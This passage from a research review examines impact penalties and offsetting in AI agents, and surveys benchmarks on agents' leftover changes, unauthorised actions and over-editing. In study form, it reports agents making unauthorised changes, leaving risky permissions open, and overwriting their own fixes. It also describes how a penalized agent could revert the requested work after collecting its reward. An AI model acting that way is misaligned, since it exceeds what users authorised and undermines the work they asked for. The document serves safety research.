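Adjusting λ could make this worse. If an intruder uses the open folder, the method records a loss and raises λ, which makes restoring the permissions even less attractive. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the baseline is always safe, but doing nothing is often unsafe after a risky intermediate step.

A different baseline would help. If restoring the permissions were the baseline, the agent would incur no penalty for restoring them and would incur one for leaving the folder open. Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations as the baseline in the MACHIAVELLI games, which have no action for doing nothing. On the programming tasks, they tested four ways of choosing the baseline, and the rate of flawed patches stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%, against a target of 10%. That suggests the choice matters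 little for controlling the rate, but it could still determine whether an agent cleans up.

The programming experiment could not have shown any of this, because each "action" in it was a whole patch. An agent that created a debugging file and deleted it before submitting would incur no penalty for either step. Comparing whole pieces of work resembles the compromise Naiff and Goel discussed, and seems to suit cleanup better than comparing single commands.

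*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids one part of the problem by penalising only losses. This penalty does not discourage an improvement such as restoring permissions, but it does not give the agent a reason to make it either. A second term rewards actions that leave another agent better off than doing nothing would, which could give the agent a reason to make the improvement if an earlier step had put someone else at risk.

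Their experiments don't test this, because the main side effect is smashing a water vat, which the agent can't repair. In a layout with a person trapped in a vat, agents with the penalty alone rescued the person in 0.3% of episodes, and adding the second term raised the rate to 99.8%. The agent was a small neural network on a 7 × 5 grid, so the results are little evidence about language models.

Written instructions are another way to steer language-model agents. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) derived 15 rules from 461 records of coding agents misbehaving. Each rule specifies when it applies, what to avoid, what to do instead and any exceptions. On 100 new tasks, each run three times, the rules reduced the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69.0% to 26.7%. Every task contained a planted problem, so these rates don't describe ordinary work.

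Rules like these create no incentive to offset, because they impose no accumulating penalty that the agent could avoid by undoing its effects. If loosely worded, they can still discourage an agent from undoing effects that it should undo. For example, one rule is to avoid unrelated cleanup when editing source code, and an agent following it would have to recognise that removing its own leftovers is related to the task.

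### Files, servers and permissions

Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. The agent writes a short script to reproduce the bug, starts a test server, and widens the permissions on a folder so the server can write its log there. Then it edits the file that contains the bug, and the tests pass.

| Change | Role | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The edited file | the task itself | keep it |
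| Reports now show the right dates | consequence of the task | keep it |
| The script | a means | delete it |
| The running test server | a means | stop it after the last test |
| The wider permissions | a means that creates a risk | restore them as soon as the server no longer needs them |

The criterion from the front door and conveyor belt examples applies here with little change, and so do its complications. If a colleague has started using the test server, stopping it is no longer harmless, much as in the bridge example. If the server was already running when the agent arrived, stopping it would be a side effect rather than a repair. The agent therefore needs a record of its own changes. Comparing the machine's current state with its starting state provides that record only if nobody else is working on the machine.

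Undoing the task itself would be unusually easy, because programmers keep their files under version control, which can restore an edited file with one command. By the earlier inequality, a long-running agent with a recurring penalty and an initial inaction baseline would have a strong reason to run that command after collecting its reward. That reason disappears if the agent has no such penalty or stops when it submits its work. Present agents therefore seem more likely to leave too many changes behind than to undo what somebody asked for.

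### What agents leave behind

The closest measurement is *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents full control of computer systems with faults to repair or software to install. It tested 18 combinations of agent program and model on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each task. Every combination left something behind. Agents passed 38.9% of the checks on cleanup, compared with 91.5% of those on whether the system worked and 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last.

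The gap is large, but the three rates come from different sets of tasks, because not every task included every kind of check. The cleanup checks cover traces of the original fault as well as anything the agent itself left behind, so 38.9% is not the rate at which agents undo their own steps.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, found much tidier behaviour. They studied 6,728 successful patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of 500 programming tasks. They split each patch into blocks, reverted one block at a time, and counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded. Most of these came from the fix itself, and only 154 of the 3,987 came from steps in which the agent was exploring or debugging.

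These results are compatible. A patch contains only changes to the project's files, so a server left running or an open folder elsewhere on the machine would not appear in it. Goel and colleagues also studied only runs that solved the task.

Debugging steps left 4,676 extra blocks in test files, mostly tests that the agent wrote before the fix. Such a test is a means to the fix, so under a literal reading of the criterion, the agent should delete it. But in a sample of 271 tasks, the tests that agents added detected 68% of the artificial bugs the researchers inserted, so deleting them would often undo a useful effect.

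Their attempt to remove unneeded code automatically shows how undoing can go too far. A program that reverted a block of code whenever the tests visible to the agent still passed without it found 67% of the unneeded code. But more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task. When the researchers asked the agent to review its own changes, it found only 36% of the unneeded code, but 66% of the code it picked out was unneeded. Visible tests are a poor guide to what the task requires, for much the same reason that a task reward is.

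*Coherence Collapse* (2026) identifies five cases in which a coding agent wrote a correct fix and later corrupted or overwrote it. The agents had no penalty to avoid, so this only resembles unwanted offsetting, and five cases are too few to show how often it happens.

### What a final check can miss

Many benchmarks check the system only after the agent has finished. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), for example, uses a hidden test after the run to check the agent's working environment for a specific unintended harm. An agent that caused the harm and then repaired it would get the same test result as one that never caused it.

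*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead checks every change the agent makes along the way. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Under this rule, an agent that cancelled the wrong meeting and then reinstated it would still fail. That seems right when people have already received the cancellation. The rule would be too strict for temporary files, unless the list allowed the agent to create and delete them.

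The timing of the final check also matters. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, notes that some benchmarks don't specify what happens to processes still running when scoring begins. In such a benchmark, a test server that the agent forgot to shut down could go unnoticed.

Other benchmarks test related problems. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) tests edits to office documents and counts the specified consequences of a change as part of the task. If a figure in a spreadsheet changes, the chart and conclusions that depend on it must change too. Its designers had to specify these consequences for each task, as they would for a state-based reward. In *RepoClean* (2026), the task is to remove obsolete code, so the agent should not put the code back. *SWE-Residual* (2026) starts an agent from whatever a failed earlier attempt left behind, including installed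 software and running processes. The second agent has to work out which of those changes to keep, though it made none of them.

None of these benchmarks measures offsetting directly, and searches of the 2025 and 2026 literature found no study of language-model agents that does. A suitable test would have to record which changes the agent made as a means and which the user asked for, then score how many of the means it undid and how many of the requested changes it kept. Both scores are needed because an agent could get full marks on the first by restoring the whole machine from a backup, including the file it had just fixed, and on the second by never undoing anything, as agents could in the belt worlds.
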